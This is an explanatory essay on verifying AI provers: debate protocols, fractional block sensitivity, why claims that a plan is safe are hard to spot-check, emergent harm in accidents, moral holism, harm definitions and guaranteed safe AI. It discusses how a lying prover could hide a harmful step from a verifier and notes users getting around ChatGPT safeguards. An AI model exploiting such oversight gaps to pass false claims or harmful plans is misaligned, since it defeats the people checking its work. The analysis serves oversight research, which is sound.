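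*How to Avoid Debate* uses an interactive proof of proximity to get soundness against any prover, which fingerprints cannot give. The verifier tests a long list by reading a few entries, and rejects any list that is far from valid, meaning that more than a share ε of its entries would have to change to make it valid. If the claim is false, the program rejects the genuine verdicts and, by robustness, every list that differs from them in at most a share ε of the places. The genuine list is therefore far from any list the program would accept, so the test will probably reject it.

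But the verifier does not have the genuine list, so it has to ask the prover for entries. It can check a verdict by asking a person the question, but it must also check that the program would have asked that question. If the program fixes all its questions in advance, an ordinary interactive proof can confirm this, because choosing the questions then involves no human judgment.

Checking is harder when later questions depend on earlier verdicts. A test of proximity shows only that some valid list lies close to the genuine one. There may be several such lists, and the prover could switch between them during the questioning. Chen, Kalai and Xi prevent this with checksums, short summaries that the prover sends at the start. Two different lists cannot share a checksum if both lie close to the genuine one. The verifier then works back from the result, one layer of questions at a time, until it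 reaches questions that depend on no earlier verdict.

| Setting | Sound against | Questions to the oracle, in order of size |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | Any prover | 1/ε |
| Robust, *d* layers of questions | Any prover | *d*/ε, apart from logarithmic factors |
| Robust, with fingerprints | Provers with realistic resources | 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle | Provers with realistic resources | 1 |

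The last line applies when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that also answers questions at points with no ordinary meaning. It does not require robustness. The prover commits to a polynomial *G* that encodes the program's questions and a polynomial *F* that encodes the answers, and proves that the program accepts them. The verifier then picks a random number *u* and asks the oracle whether its answer to *G*(*u*) is *F*(*u*). With 1,024 questions and an oracle of degree 20, a false *F* can agree with the oracle at no more than 20,480 points, a negligible share of a field with 2<sup>128</sup> elements.

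An engineer can't answer such questions, as the example of pumps in states 5 and 10 showed. Chen, Kalai and Xi present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

All four protocols require a written program that turns the verdicts into a result. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open what to do when nobody knows how to do the task well enough to write such a program. They also leave open which realistic tasks are robust. The contract in their introduction does not seem robust, because every passage has to be correct. One bad passage in 1,000 would change the answer, so the verifier would need on the order of 1,000 judgments.

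### Fractional block sensitivity

Li, Chen and Xun, who had corrected the stability definition, published a more exact measure with Brown-Cohen in October 2026. The measure, fractional block sensitivity, comes from the study of how many bits an algorithm must read. It applies to one division of a claim into sub-claims and Alice's answers to them.

A set of Alice's answers is a sensitive block if reversing exactly those answers would change the answer for the whole. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that meets these conditions. If Alice's answers are true, it equals the smallest ρ for which the division is ρ-stable.

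With 66 of 99 studies claimed in favour, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66. A weight of 1/17 for each of them is therefore enough, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. In general, if a claim needs at least *m* supporting sub-claims and Alice says that *c* of them hold, then

ρ = *c* / (*c* − *m* + 1).

| Rule | Alice's answers | Errors needed to change the result | ρ | Chance that one weighted check finds an error, if the claim is false |
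|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 | 66 hold | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| Most of 99 | 50 hold | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All of 99 | All hold | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |
| At least 7 of 10 | 8 hold | 2 | 4 | At least 25% |
| One named sub-claim decides | It holds | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The last row shows that a claim can depend on a single judgment and still be easy to check. A single weight of 1 covers every sensitive block because everyone knows which judgment matters. When all 99 sub-claims must hold, a single error can also change the verdict, but it could be in any of the 99.

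An ε-robust computation always has a ρ of at most about 1/ε, since equal weights on all the verdicts are enough. Unequal weights often add up to less. In the first row, equal weights on all 99 studies would add up to 5.8, but there is no need to check the 33 that Alice says do not support the drug.

Robustness must also hold for every input the program might receive. A program that counts studies is not robust, because some other collection of studies might split 50 to 49. The October measure depends only on the question at hand, so a wide margin in this literature is enough.

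### The objection that a claim is too sensitive

Li and colleagues build a debate on this measure. Both sides agree beforehand on the aggregator, a limit for ρ and a number of levels *d*:

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She divides it into sub-claims and answers each one. If the aggregator does not turn these into her answer for the whole, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it is above the limit, he objects that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.
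4. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
5. After *d* levels, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

If Alice's main answer is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the result. That block has weight at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrongly answered sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds at every level, so a single run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

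With five levels and ten sub-claims for each claim, there are 100,000 final sub-claims. If each conclusion needs seven of its ten sub-claims to hold and Alice says eight do, ρ is 4 and ρ<sup>5</sup> is 1,024. About 4,700 runs then give 99 percent confidence. If every sub-claim has to hold, ρ is 10 and ρ<sup>5</sup> is 100,000, so the method saves no work compared with checking all 100,000 final sub-claims.

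Bob needs only the aggregator and Alice's answers. He can play his part without knowing which sub-claims are false, so a computer that the verifier trusts could replace him. That makes him more like the coin in Chang and colleagues' halving procedure than the rival in the 2018 debates. The halving procedure is a special case. A stretch of computation is correct only if both halves are, so ρ is 2, and ten levels give a chance of 1/1,024.

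Because Bob's procedure is fixed, honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice for each player whatever the other does. Alice always wins if she answers correctly and stays within the limit, and Bob exposes any false claim after enough runs if he follows the procedure. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, so a city with a single plan could rely on it if its claim could be suitably divided.

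Dividing a claim into sub-claims requires an aggregator that gives the right answer for the whole claim whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right, and a person must be able to confirm easily that it does. For most of the false claims that passed in Ought's trial with film reviews, the failure was at this step.

### Whose work the lower bound limits

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker that sees the whole tree of sub-claims, may talk to Alice and may ask the oracle *m* questions. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every division, then for any such checker there is a second set of human judgments that reverses the main answer but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

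This is a stronger version of the argument from two oracles. To be right 99 percent of the time under both sets of judgments, a checker must ask at least 0.98 × ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions, which is 1,004 if ρ is 4 and *d* is 5. The theorem assumes that each final sub-claim is a different question. It also takes the tree as given, so Alice might still find another tree with a lower ρ.

The bound of 1,004 questions limits the search for a flaw more than it limits human labour, because it covers Bob and the judge together, and the judge may have to answer very few of them. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate needs only one answer from her, but its running time grows with the full 100,000 sub-claims. When ρ is low, Bob has far less to search. If he can predict her answers, he can make most of the checks himself and show her only a sub-claim he expects her to reject.

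It also assumes that the checker learns about the judgments only by asking. Suppose Bob knows from his training that one of the 50 favourable studies used fabricated data. He names the study, the judge confirms this, and the debate ends after one question, although ρ is 50. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a checker who must be ready for any set of judgments, because Bob's knowledge would not help him if a different study were at fault.

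Training gives models a great deal of information about what people will say, so the bound may often be too pessimistic. The bound matters most for obfuscated arguments, where by definition Bob lacks this information. Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will have to use something about human judgment beyond its answers. They doubt that anyone can do this the way arithmetisation does for formulas, because that would require reading the "code" behind a person's judgment.

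### Are sensitive claims suspect anyway?

The objection in step 3 defeats some true claims. If exactly 50 of 99 studies support the drug, Alice loses even if she reports this correctly. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural. They argue that people should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy judgments at every step and would fail if one of them changed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend stability in the same way.

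Suppose, for example, that each of 99 verdicts has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong. If the reported split is 50 to 49, the true majority goes the other way about 35 percent of the time. If the split is 66 to 33, this almost never happens. Even if the errors were coordinated in the most damaging way, stability would limit the risk for the 66 to 33 split to 3.9 × 2 percent, or about 8 percent.

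But sensitivity alone is no reason for distrust, because the risk in the same formula depends on ρ multiplied by the error rate of the judgments. If 1,024 sub-claims must all hold and each verdict has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong at most about 0.1 percent of the time. A mathematical proof is as sensitive as an argument can be, and people rightly trust one that a computer has checked line by line.

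Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the relevant problems might fall into two classes. Mathematical claims depend precisely on every step, and provers could support them with formal proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. Scientific claims rest on a lot of noisy evidence, and debate could handle those. They call this an optimistic hope. The contract with 1,000 passages fits neither class, because every passage matters and each needs a human reader. The claim that no step of a plan is harmful also fits neither class.

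A defeat on grounds of sensitivity also doesn't show which answer is right. When the studies split 50 to 49, Alice would be just as vulnerable if she gave the opposite answer and reported 49 in favour, because one change among the other 50 would reverse her result. Bob can object to either answer, so the protocol leaves the question undecided, and someone has to choose what to do without a verdict.

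### Asking several people

*How to Avoid Debate* suggests that redundancy could make many tasks robust. A program could rephrase a question, or put it to several people and take the majority answer. The paper leaves a formal version of this idea to later work.

Extra opinions reduce random error. If each engineer independently misjudges 10 percent of the steps in a plan, the majority verdict of five engineers is wrong on fewer than 1 percent. In a plan of 1,024 steps, that still means about nine wrong verdicts. Being 99 percent sure that every majority verdict was right would take 19 engineers per step.

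Extra opinions do not, however, make a lying prover's lie easier to find. Suppose the program approves a plan only if a majority of five engineers approves each step. To hide one bad step, the prover has to misreport three of the 5,120 verdicts. A random check of one verdict finds the lie with probability about 1/1,707, compared with 1/1,024 with one engineer per step. Under the October measure, sensitivities multiply from level to level. A majority of five unanimous verdicts has a ρ of 5/3, which raises the total from 1,024 to about 1,707. Adding a layer of this kind cannot lower the total, since ρ is at least 1 for any answer that some change of verdicts could reverse.

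Majority votes also don't protect against errors that people share. All 19 engineers would approve step 811 of the water plan if they read only that step, and rephrasing the question would not help.

Redundant evidence works better than redundant opinions. In the code-review example, the programmer adds overlapping tests so that the conclusion still holds if some of them are worthless. The conclusion can then be false only if many tests are bad, so a reviewer who samples them has a good chance of finding a bad one. This works only if several independent pieces of evidence bear on the same conclusion.

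## Harm as a property of a whole plan

This kind of redundancy is hard to build into the claim that a plan is harmless. If one step of the water plan poisons a reservoir, even the best evidence about the other 1,023 steps does not make up for it. Where the harm lies determines how much the engineer has to read to find a fault and how she should combine her verdicts.

### Where the harm can lie

The simplest harmful plan contains a step that is harmful in itself, such as the chlorine overdose in step 640. Other plans contain steps that are harmful only together, such as steps 307 and 811, which between them take both pumps out of service.

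In still other plans, the harm does not appear in any step. The plan may leave something out, such as a test of the water before a repaired main goes back into use. It may be dangerous because of its surroundings, since a two-hour shutdown that most customers would hardly notice could harm patients at a dialysis clinic the plan does not mention. Or the harm may depend on someone's purpose. If one step sends a contractor a map of every valve, nobody can tell from the plan whether the contractor wants it for repairs or for sabotage.

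| Where the harm lies | What a check has to read | Rule for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| In one step | That step | Safe if every step is safe |
| In several steps together | The steps that clash, and any other step that might prevent the clash | Safe if every group of steps is safe |
| In an omission | A list of what the plan needs, and the step that meets each need | Safe if the plan meets every need on the list |
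| In the plan's surroundings or purpose | Evidence from outside the plan | None that anyone can write down in advance |

The rule in the first row, logical AND, is a common aggregator. Li and colleagues describe it as a classic debate strategy, in which a claim holds because all its supporting sub-claims do. For the pump clash, the rule gives the wrong answer even though every verdict is correct, so checking the engineer's verdicts more carefully would not help.

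An omission is easy to detect once someone has listed what the plan needs. If the list includes a water test, the prover has to name the step that performs it, and the engineer reads that step. But a plan with no water test will pass if nobody thought to put one on the list.

### Why safety is the most sensitive claim

If the engineer could find all harm by judging single steps, the claim that the plan is safe would depend on 1,024 verdicts, and changing any one of them would change the answer.

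The sensitivity ρ can never exceed the number of verdicts, here 1,024, because a weight of 1 for each verdict always satisfies the definition of ρ. A claim of safety reaches that limit, because each verdict could reverse the result by itself. Dividing the plan into halves, quarters and so on does not reduce the sensitivity, because the sensitivities of the levels multiply to 1,024.

The claim that the plan is harmful has the lowest possible sensitivity. If the prover says that only step 640 is harmful, only reversing that verdict would change the answer, so ρ is 1. The engineer can confirm that a plan is harmful by reading one step, but she needs on the order of 1,024 spot checks to confirm that it is harmless.

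*How to Avoid Debate* treats robustness as a natural assumption because a result means little if a few changed human answers would reverse it. That assumption is dangerous for a safety verdict, which one justified objection should reverse. A program could tolerate objections to 1 percent of the steps so that a few mistaken objections would not make it reject a harmless plan, but it would also approve a plan that poisoned ten reservoirs if those steps made up less than 1 percent of the total.

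Harm that builds up gradually is an exception. Nancy Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, describes the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, as harm of this kind. Under financial and political pressure, the company and its Indian subsidiary eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff. Together these decisions left the plant in a state where any slight error could cause a major accident, although no single decision had made it dangerous.

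Spot checks can work well for a claim that small reductions in a plan's safety margin have not added up to danger. Suppose a plan becomes dangerous once 100 of its steps have each used up a little of the margin, and the prover admits to 20 such steps. If the plan is dangerous, at least 80 of the other 1,004 steps also reduce the margin. Checking one of the 1,004 at random has about an 8 percent chance of finding a lie, and 56 checks are enough for 99 percent confidence. The calculation assumes that the margin-reducing steps each use up about the same amount and that the engineer can recognise one when she reads it.

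### Counting the possible clashes

An engineer who tried to rule out clashes by judging groups of steps would soon run out of time. The table is based on one minute per group and 2,080 working hours a year.

| Steps in each group | Number of groups | Bits needed to name one | Time to judge them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10 | 17 hours |
| 2 | 523,776 | 20 | 4.2 years |
| 3 | 178,433,024 | 30 | About 1,430 years |
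| 4 | 45,545,029,376 | 40 | About 365,000 years |

She would also need to check combinations larger than pairs. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that AI components that are safe alone can be unsafe together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports failures that appear only when three changes to an AI agent's components are combined, even though each change and each pair of changes is safe.

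With so many verdicts, even rare mistakes add up. If the engineer wrongly objected to one harmless pair in 10,000, a good plan would draw about 52 objections.

An opponent who knows which two steps clash can spare her nearly all of this work by naming them. This takes 20 bits, or 19 if the parties have numbered the pairs in advance.

Steps 307 and 811 clash only if none of the 503 steps between them returns pump A to service or supplies a substitute. The engineer doesn't need to read all 503, because Alice has every reason to point out such a step if it exists, and she can name it with only ten more bits. A check that read pairs of steps without letting anyone reply would raise a false alarm about every plan that overhauls one pump after the other.

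### Accidents in which every component worked

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the way a system's components interact. Nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is acceptably safe by examining a single valve, and she considers it meaningless even to call the valve safe without saying where it is used. An engineer can, however, establish the valve's reliability, which is how likely it is to meet its specification under given conditions.

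By this argument, even step 640 is not harmful in itself. If earlier steps had isolated the reservoir for disinfection and later ones flushed it, ten times the safe drinking dose might be reasonable. The engineer objects to the step because she assumes people will drink the water. Judging steps one at a time works only when such background assumptions are true.

Leveson illustrates the point with an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had followed an instruction that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had already entered the reactor, but the computer had only just begun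 to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

Every component, including the software, had worked as specified. The catalyst, the oil warning and the rule about freezing the controls were dangerous only in combination, so a review of any two of them could have missed the problem.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a better-known example, though the evidence is less clear. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, a magnetic sensor in each of the three landing legs was supposed to detect touchdown and trigger descent engine shutdown. The most probable explanation is that the legs produced false signals when they unfolded, and that the software treated these as a touchdown and shut the engines down too early.

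Leveson counts this as an accident in which the components met their requirements. She attributes it to the design of the whole system, including how engineers divided its functions among the components. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which investigated the loss, gave a narrower underlying cause. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that the team blamed inadequate software design and testing. Engineers had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly for a test, so the test did not reveal the false signals, and nobody repeated it with the correct wiring.

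The two accounts are compatible if the software did what its specification required and the specification should have required more. But no flight data confirm that the engines shut down early. In *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory called the evidence for an early shutdown compelling but could not rule out six other plausible failures. The reactor is therefore the clearer case of an accident without a faulty component.

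### Whether parts keep their moral value

Philosophers have a related dispute about how the value of a whole depends on its parts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that two bad things may form a whole much worse than the sum of their badness, and that even things with no value of their own could apparently form a whole of great positive or negative value. Philosophers call such wholes organic unities.

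*Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) includes malicious pleasure among its examples. If pleasure is good, suffering is bad and values simply add up, then enjoying someone else's pain makes the situation better. Yet the pleasure and the suffering together seem at least as bad as the suffering alone.

The pump clash is not an organic unity in Moore's sense. Moore's term concerns the value a thing has in itself, which he distinguished from the value of its effects, and the two shutdowns are harmful because of their effects. Someone who believes that the value of a whole is always the sum of the values of its parts can still see that the plan cuts off a district's water.

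Moore's idea is more relevant to harms that consist in a pattern. Suppose the plan includes thirty one-day outages, each a minor nuisance. If all thirty hit the same poor district, many people would call the plan unfair, even if the total inconvenience were no greater than with an even spread across the city. Campbell Brown's *The Composition of Reasons* (2013) gives the neutral example of pencils scattered around a room, where being scattered is a property of the collection that no single pencil can have.

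In *Are there organic unities?*, Jonathan Dancy (2003) goes further than Moore and argues that even a part's intrinsic value can vary with context. Moore held that a part has the same value in every whole. Dancy makes a similar claim, which he calls holism, about reasons for action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all, depending on the situation.

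Other philosophers hold that moral reasons count the same way, for or against an act, in every case. W. D. Ross held in 1930 that breaking a promise always counts against an act, although another duty may outweigh it. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a middle position on which only some considerations can count for an act in one context and against it in another. Dancy has conceded that his holism may have a few exceptions, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain.

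To assess a plan in pieces, a judge needs steps whose moral significance stays the same and a rule for combining her assessments. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) calls this rule the combinatorial function. It takes all the reasons for and against each available act, with their weights, and determines which acts are right and which are wrong. It combines moral reasons as an aggregator combines sub-claims. For a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain, the rule is to add up the pleasures, subtract the pains and choose an act with the highest total.

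Dancy and other particularists, who doubt that morality rests on principles, hold that no finite formula can express this function. If they are right, nobody could write down a complete aggregator for the claim that a plan is morally wrong, and any protocol that requires one could cover at most part of morality.

Berker argues that the particularists' position undermines itself. If a reason can count for an act in one context and against it in another, and no formula describes how reasons combine, it is unclear what it means for something to count in favour of an act. He compares this to a physics in which the force between two particles depends on all the other particles and no formula gives the total force, so that it would be hard to explain what an individual force was.

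Even if Ross is right that reasons keep their direction, judging a plan step by step can still go wrong. Brown shows that reasons could even keep the same weight everywhere without their combined weight being the sum of their individual weights. If it were always the sum, anyone with reason to put milk in coffee would have just as much reason to put it in whisky. But the weights of coffee, whisky and milk can stay constant if each combination also has a weight of its own. Similarly, each of the two pump shutdowns could count slightly against the plan wherever it appears, while the combination counts heavily against it.

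Spot checks would be unreliable even if a plan's harm were simply the sum of the effects of its steps. If 1,023 steps each did one unit of good and the remaining step did a million units of harm, the plan would be terrible, but a random check would probably miss the harmful step.

The philosophical dispute therefore matters little for the pump clash, which all sides can recognise as harmful. It matters more when judging, for example, whether the pattern of outages is fair, because people may disagree about what the parts are worth and how to combine them.

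### Stating the interaction in a sentence

Whether a claim is local depends partly on its wording. The engineer cannot tell whether step 811 is safe by reading only step 811. But once Bob has written "pump A is away when step 811 shuts down pump B", she can check that by reading a few lines of the plan. Similarly, nobody can tell whether a valve is safe from the valve alone, but "this valve opens only at a pressure that would burst the tank" is a short claim about two components.

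The lander's fault was also easy to state once investigators had identified it. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) reports that JPL concluded one line of code would have fixed the problem.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers defend constant moral reasons in the same way, by including the relevant context in the reason itself. In one of Berker's examples, the fact that you borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but perhaps not if the lender stole it. With the context included, the reason is that you borrowed the book from someone entitled to have it back, which can count in the same direction every time. Heathwood describes a similar defence of adding up values. On this view, pleasure has no value until we specify what it is about, so malicious pleasure has no good part to include in the sum.

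This reply shows that an emergent harm can sometimes be checked locally. If a few facts make the plan harmful, someone can state them and a judge can check them. Such an accusation is also far less sensitive than a claim of safety, because it depends only on those few facts.

The statement does have to be short, however, and short statements can still take a lot of reading to check. To check the sentence "This plan is harmful", the engineer might have to read the whole plan and much else. Philosophers raise a similar worry about reasons that include their context, because a reason that includes too many facts will seldom occur twice. The engineer would learn little about the next shutdown from a verdict on shutting down pump B in a particular week, with pump A away, the reservoir at a certain level and a certain crew on duty.

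Someone also has to find the interaction before anyone can write it down. For familiar kinds of clash, this is much easier than checking every pair, because a running record of which pumps are in service reveals every pump clash in one pass. But even a well-chosen test can miss an interaction. Engineers ran a test that could have revealed the lander's false signals, but a wiring mistake hid them.

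A rival prover is a natural choice for the search, but its failure to find a clash is reassuring only if it is good at finding them. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a plan contains a harmful clash. If Bob would find 90 percent of such clashes and reports none, the chance falls to about 1 percent. If he would find only half, it falls to about 5 percent. Past plans can show how often he finds familiar kinds of clash, but they give little evidence of how often he would find kinds that nobody has yet recognised.

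### Showing that no clash exists

Checking a single pair of steps cannot prove that a plan contains no harmful interaction, because that claim covers every group of steps and everything outside the plan that they might affect. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accidents, even though engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system. It recommends methods such as interlocks, which physically prevent dangerous combinations, and decoupling, which reduces the ways one part can affect another.

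An interlock that kept pump B running whenever pump A was out of service would prevent the clash no matter how the planners arranged their steps. The engineer could then inspect one device instead of searching the plan for conflicting shutdowns.

Decoupling reduces the number of combinations to check. If the city could divide the plan into 32 independent blocks of 32 steps each, only pairs within the same block could clash. That would leave 15,872 pairs, about 3 percent of the original number. But the engineer would still need to know that the blocks were independent, which is itself a claim that no steps in different blocks interact.

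Safeguards can also create new interactions. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that used two versions of its control software so that one could compensate for errors in the other. All the software problems found during its flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. Similarly, adding ten safety steps to the water plan would create 10,285 new pairs of steps that might clash.

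Interlocks and decoupling are most useful against hazards that someone has already identified. An interlock on the pumps would keep water flowing to the district as a whole, but it would not protect the dialysis clinic from a two-hour shutdown of the water main on its street.

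## Ways to make harm checkable: definitions, models of the judge and divided roles

A general definition of harm might cover hazards that nobody had thought to list, such as the one to the dialysis clinic. It would also help to express a claim in fully formal terms, as probabilistically checkable proofs require.

### Harm as a comparison

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from the counterfactual comparative account, which they call the most widely accepted definition of harm. Under this account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. By this standard, step 811 harms the district's residents, who would have had water if pump B had stayed on.

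Philosophers have raised two serious objections to this account. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) gives an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that it did not harm him. The account also treats every failure to help as a harm. If Batman thinks of giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, yet few people would say that Batman harmed him. The philosopher Bradley calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposes replacing the concept.

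Richens and colleagues keep the comparative account and use it to quantify harm. They compare a person's utility, a measure of how well off she is, with what it would have been under a default action. The harm is the expected shortfall, with cases in which she is better off counted as zero.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent.

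| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment, but would have survived without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Doctors prefer treatment 1, but researchers can't distinguish the two treatments using a trial that records only whether patients survived. To find the 10 percent, they need a causal model, which predicts what would have happened to the same patients without treatment.

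The result also depends on the default action. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them never counts as causing harm, even if the patient has a severe allergic reaction. Similarly, if the default were the city's usual maintenance schedule, and that schedule also took both pumps out of service, a plan that repeated the mistake would not count as harmful.

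### The pump clash in a causal model

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead, a level of well-being with which to compare the outcome. In their definition, an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person's utility is below the default.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test the second condition, one puts the alternative into a causal model and recalculates the outcome. Other facts may stay fixed at their actual values, which resolves the Batman case. The cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If that fact stays fixed, he survives without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

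For the pumping station, let *a* be 1 if pump A is in service, *b* be 1 if pump B is in service, and *w* be 1 if the district has water. The model is a single equation:

*w* = *a* + *b* − *ab*.

Suppose residents have a utility of 1 with water and 0 without it, and the default utility is 1. When both pumps are out, *w* is 0, so the first condition holds. Changing *b* to 1 makes *w* equal to 1, so shutting down pump B, rather than leaving it on, caused the loss of water. Step 811 therefore harms the residents. The same calculation with *a* shows that step 307 also harms them. The two steps do not count as a joint cause, because changing either one alone would have kept the water on, and the definition excludes unnecessary parts.

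The engineer approved both steps when she read them separately. The definition gives a different result because the calculation for each pump uses the actual state of the other. It also turns the claim into a formula, although someone still has to take just as much of the plan into account. The sum-check protocol needed a value at *a* = 5 and *b* = 10, which the engineer could not supply. The formula gives −35, which is 66 in the field of 101 elements.

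In general, deciding whether an event harmed someone is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Beckers and colleagues expect most models to be small enough for a computer to try every possibility. A model of 1,024 steps might be too large for that. But if its equations are easy to compute, the problem is in PSPACE, so a capable prover could settle it with an interactive proof.

The informal work lies in supplying the model.

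| What someone must supply | In the example | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and equations | The two pumps and how they affect the water supply | Leaving out a temporary pump |
| Alternatives to each event | Leaving pump B on | Leaving out a safer date for the repair |
| Utilities | 1 with water, 0 without | Treating the clinic like any other customer |
| Default utility | 1 | Setting it too low |

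Beckers and colleagues show why the alternatives matter with the example of a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a worse collision, injuring its driver, Bob. They call a harm strict if the alternative would not have left the person worse off. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but not strictly. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as an option and he is right, the harm was strict.

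They regard disagreement about the default as a feature of the definition. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed if the default includes one, as it might in the United States, but not in a country where waiters don't expect tips. The default also determines whether an announced one-day outage harms residents. The prover must not be free to choose the default. Utilities in this model run from 0 to 1, so a prover could set the default to 0, and every plan would pass because no outcome could fall below it.

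These conditions apply to an outcome that has already occurred. To assess a plan in advance, the city also needs the probability of each possible outcome. Richens and colleagues' measure includes these probabilities, and Beckers and his co-authors give a quantitative version of their definition in *Quantifying Harm* (2022).

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around formal claims of this kind. A world model describes mathematically how a system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

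They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

One of their sample specifications is that a system should never do anything that might plausibly harm a person. They cite Beckers and colleagues for a possible definition, but acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. A definition tailored to one setting is sometimes enough. At a waterworks, a rule that pressure must stay above a stated minimum in every district would rule out the pump clash without a general theory of harm.

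*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, singles out two critiques as the most substantive. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort on identifying threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades. He is extremely sceptical that it will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

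The original proposal partly anticipates the first objection by suggesting that a world model should err on the side of caution. For example, a model could assume that every pump returns from repair a month late. This model would reject some harmless plans, but it would not miss the clash between steps 307 and 811. However, a model can only exaggerate effects that it contains, so cautious repair times will not protect the dialysis clinic's patients if nobody has included the clinic.

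Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024. Its programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematically verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems because he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway.

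In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann reports that £18 million has moved to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme's first focus is cybersecurity. In 2025 Dalrymple preferred to demonstrate a verified firewall for the internet connections of infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. It could stop an intruder from shutting down pump B, but it would let step 811 through if an authorised operator sent the command.

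This change of direction starts with cases where the critics' objection has less force, but it does not settle the dispute. A firewall deals mostly with software, whose rules someone has already written down. Ammann's longer list of possible applications includes water operations, where the model would have to describe pipes, weather and customers.

Ammann describes a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, which is again a choice of default. If the district's old pumps were about to fail and cut off its water anyway, a plan that cut off the water might add no harm by that measure. She expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care.

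### Proofs about a learned judge

The city could train a neural network to predict the engineer's verdicts instead of defining harm. A network's calculations are ordinary arithmetic, so a prover can show that a particular network's output for a particular plan was "approve". If the city keeps a fingerprint of the network, it can also check that the prover did not substitute a more lenient one.

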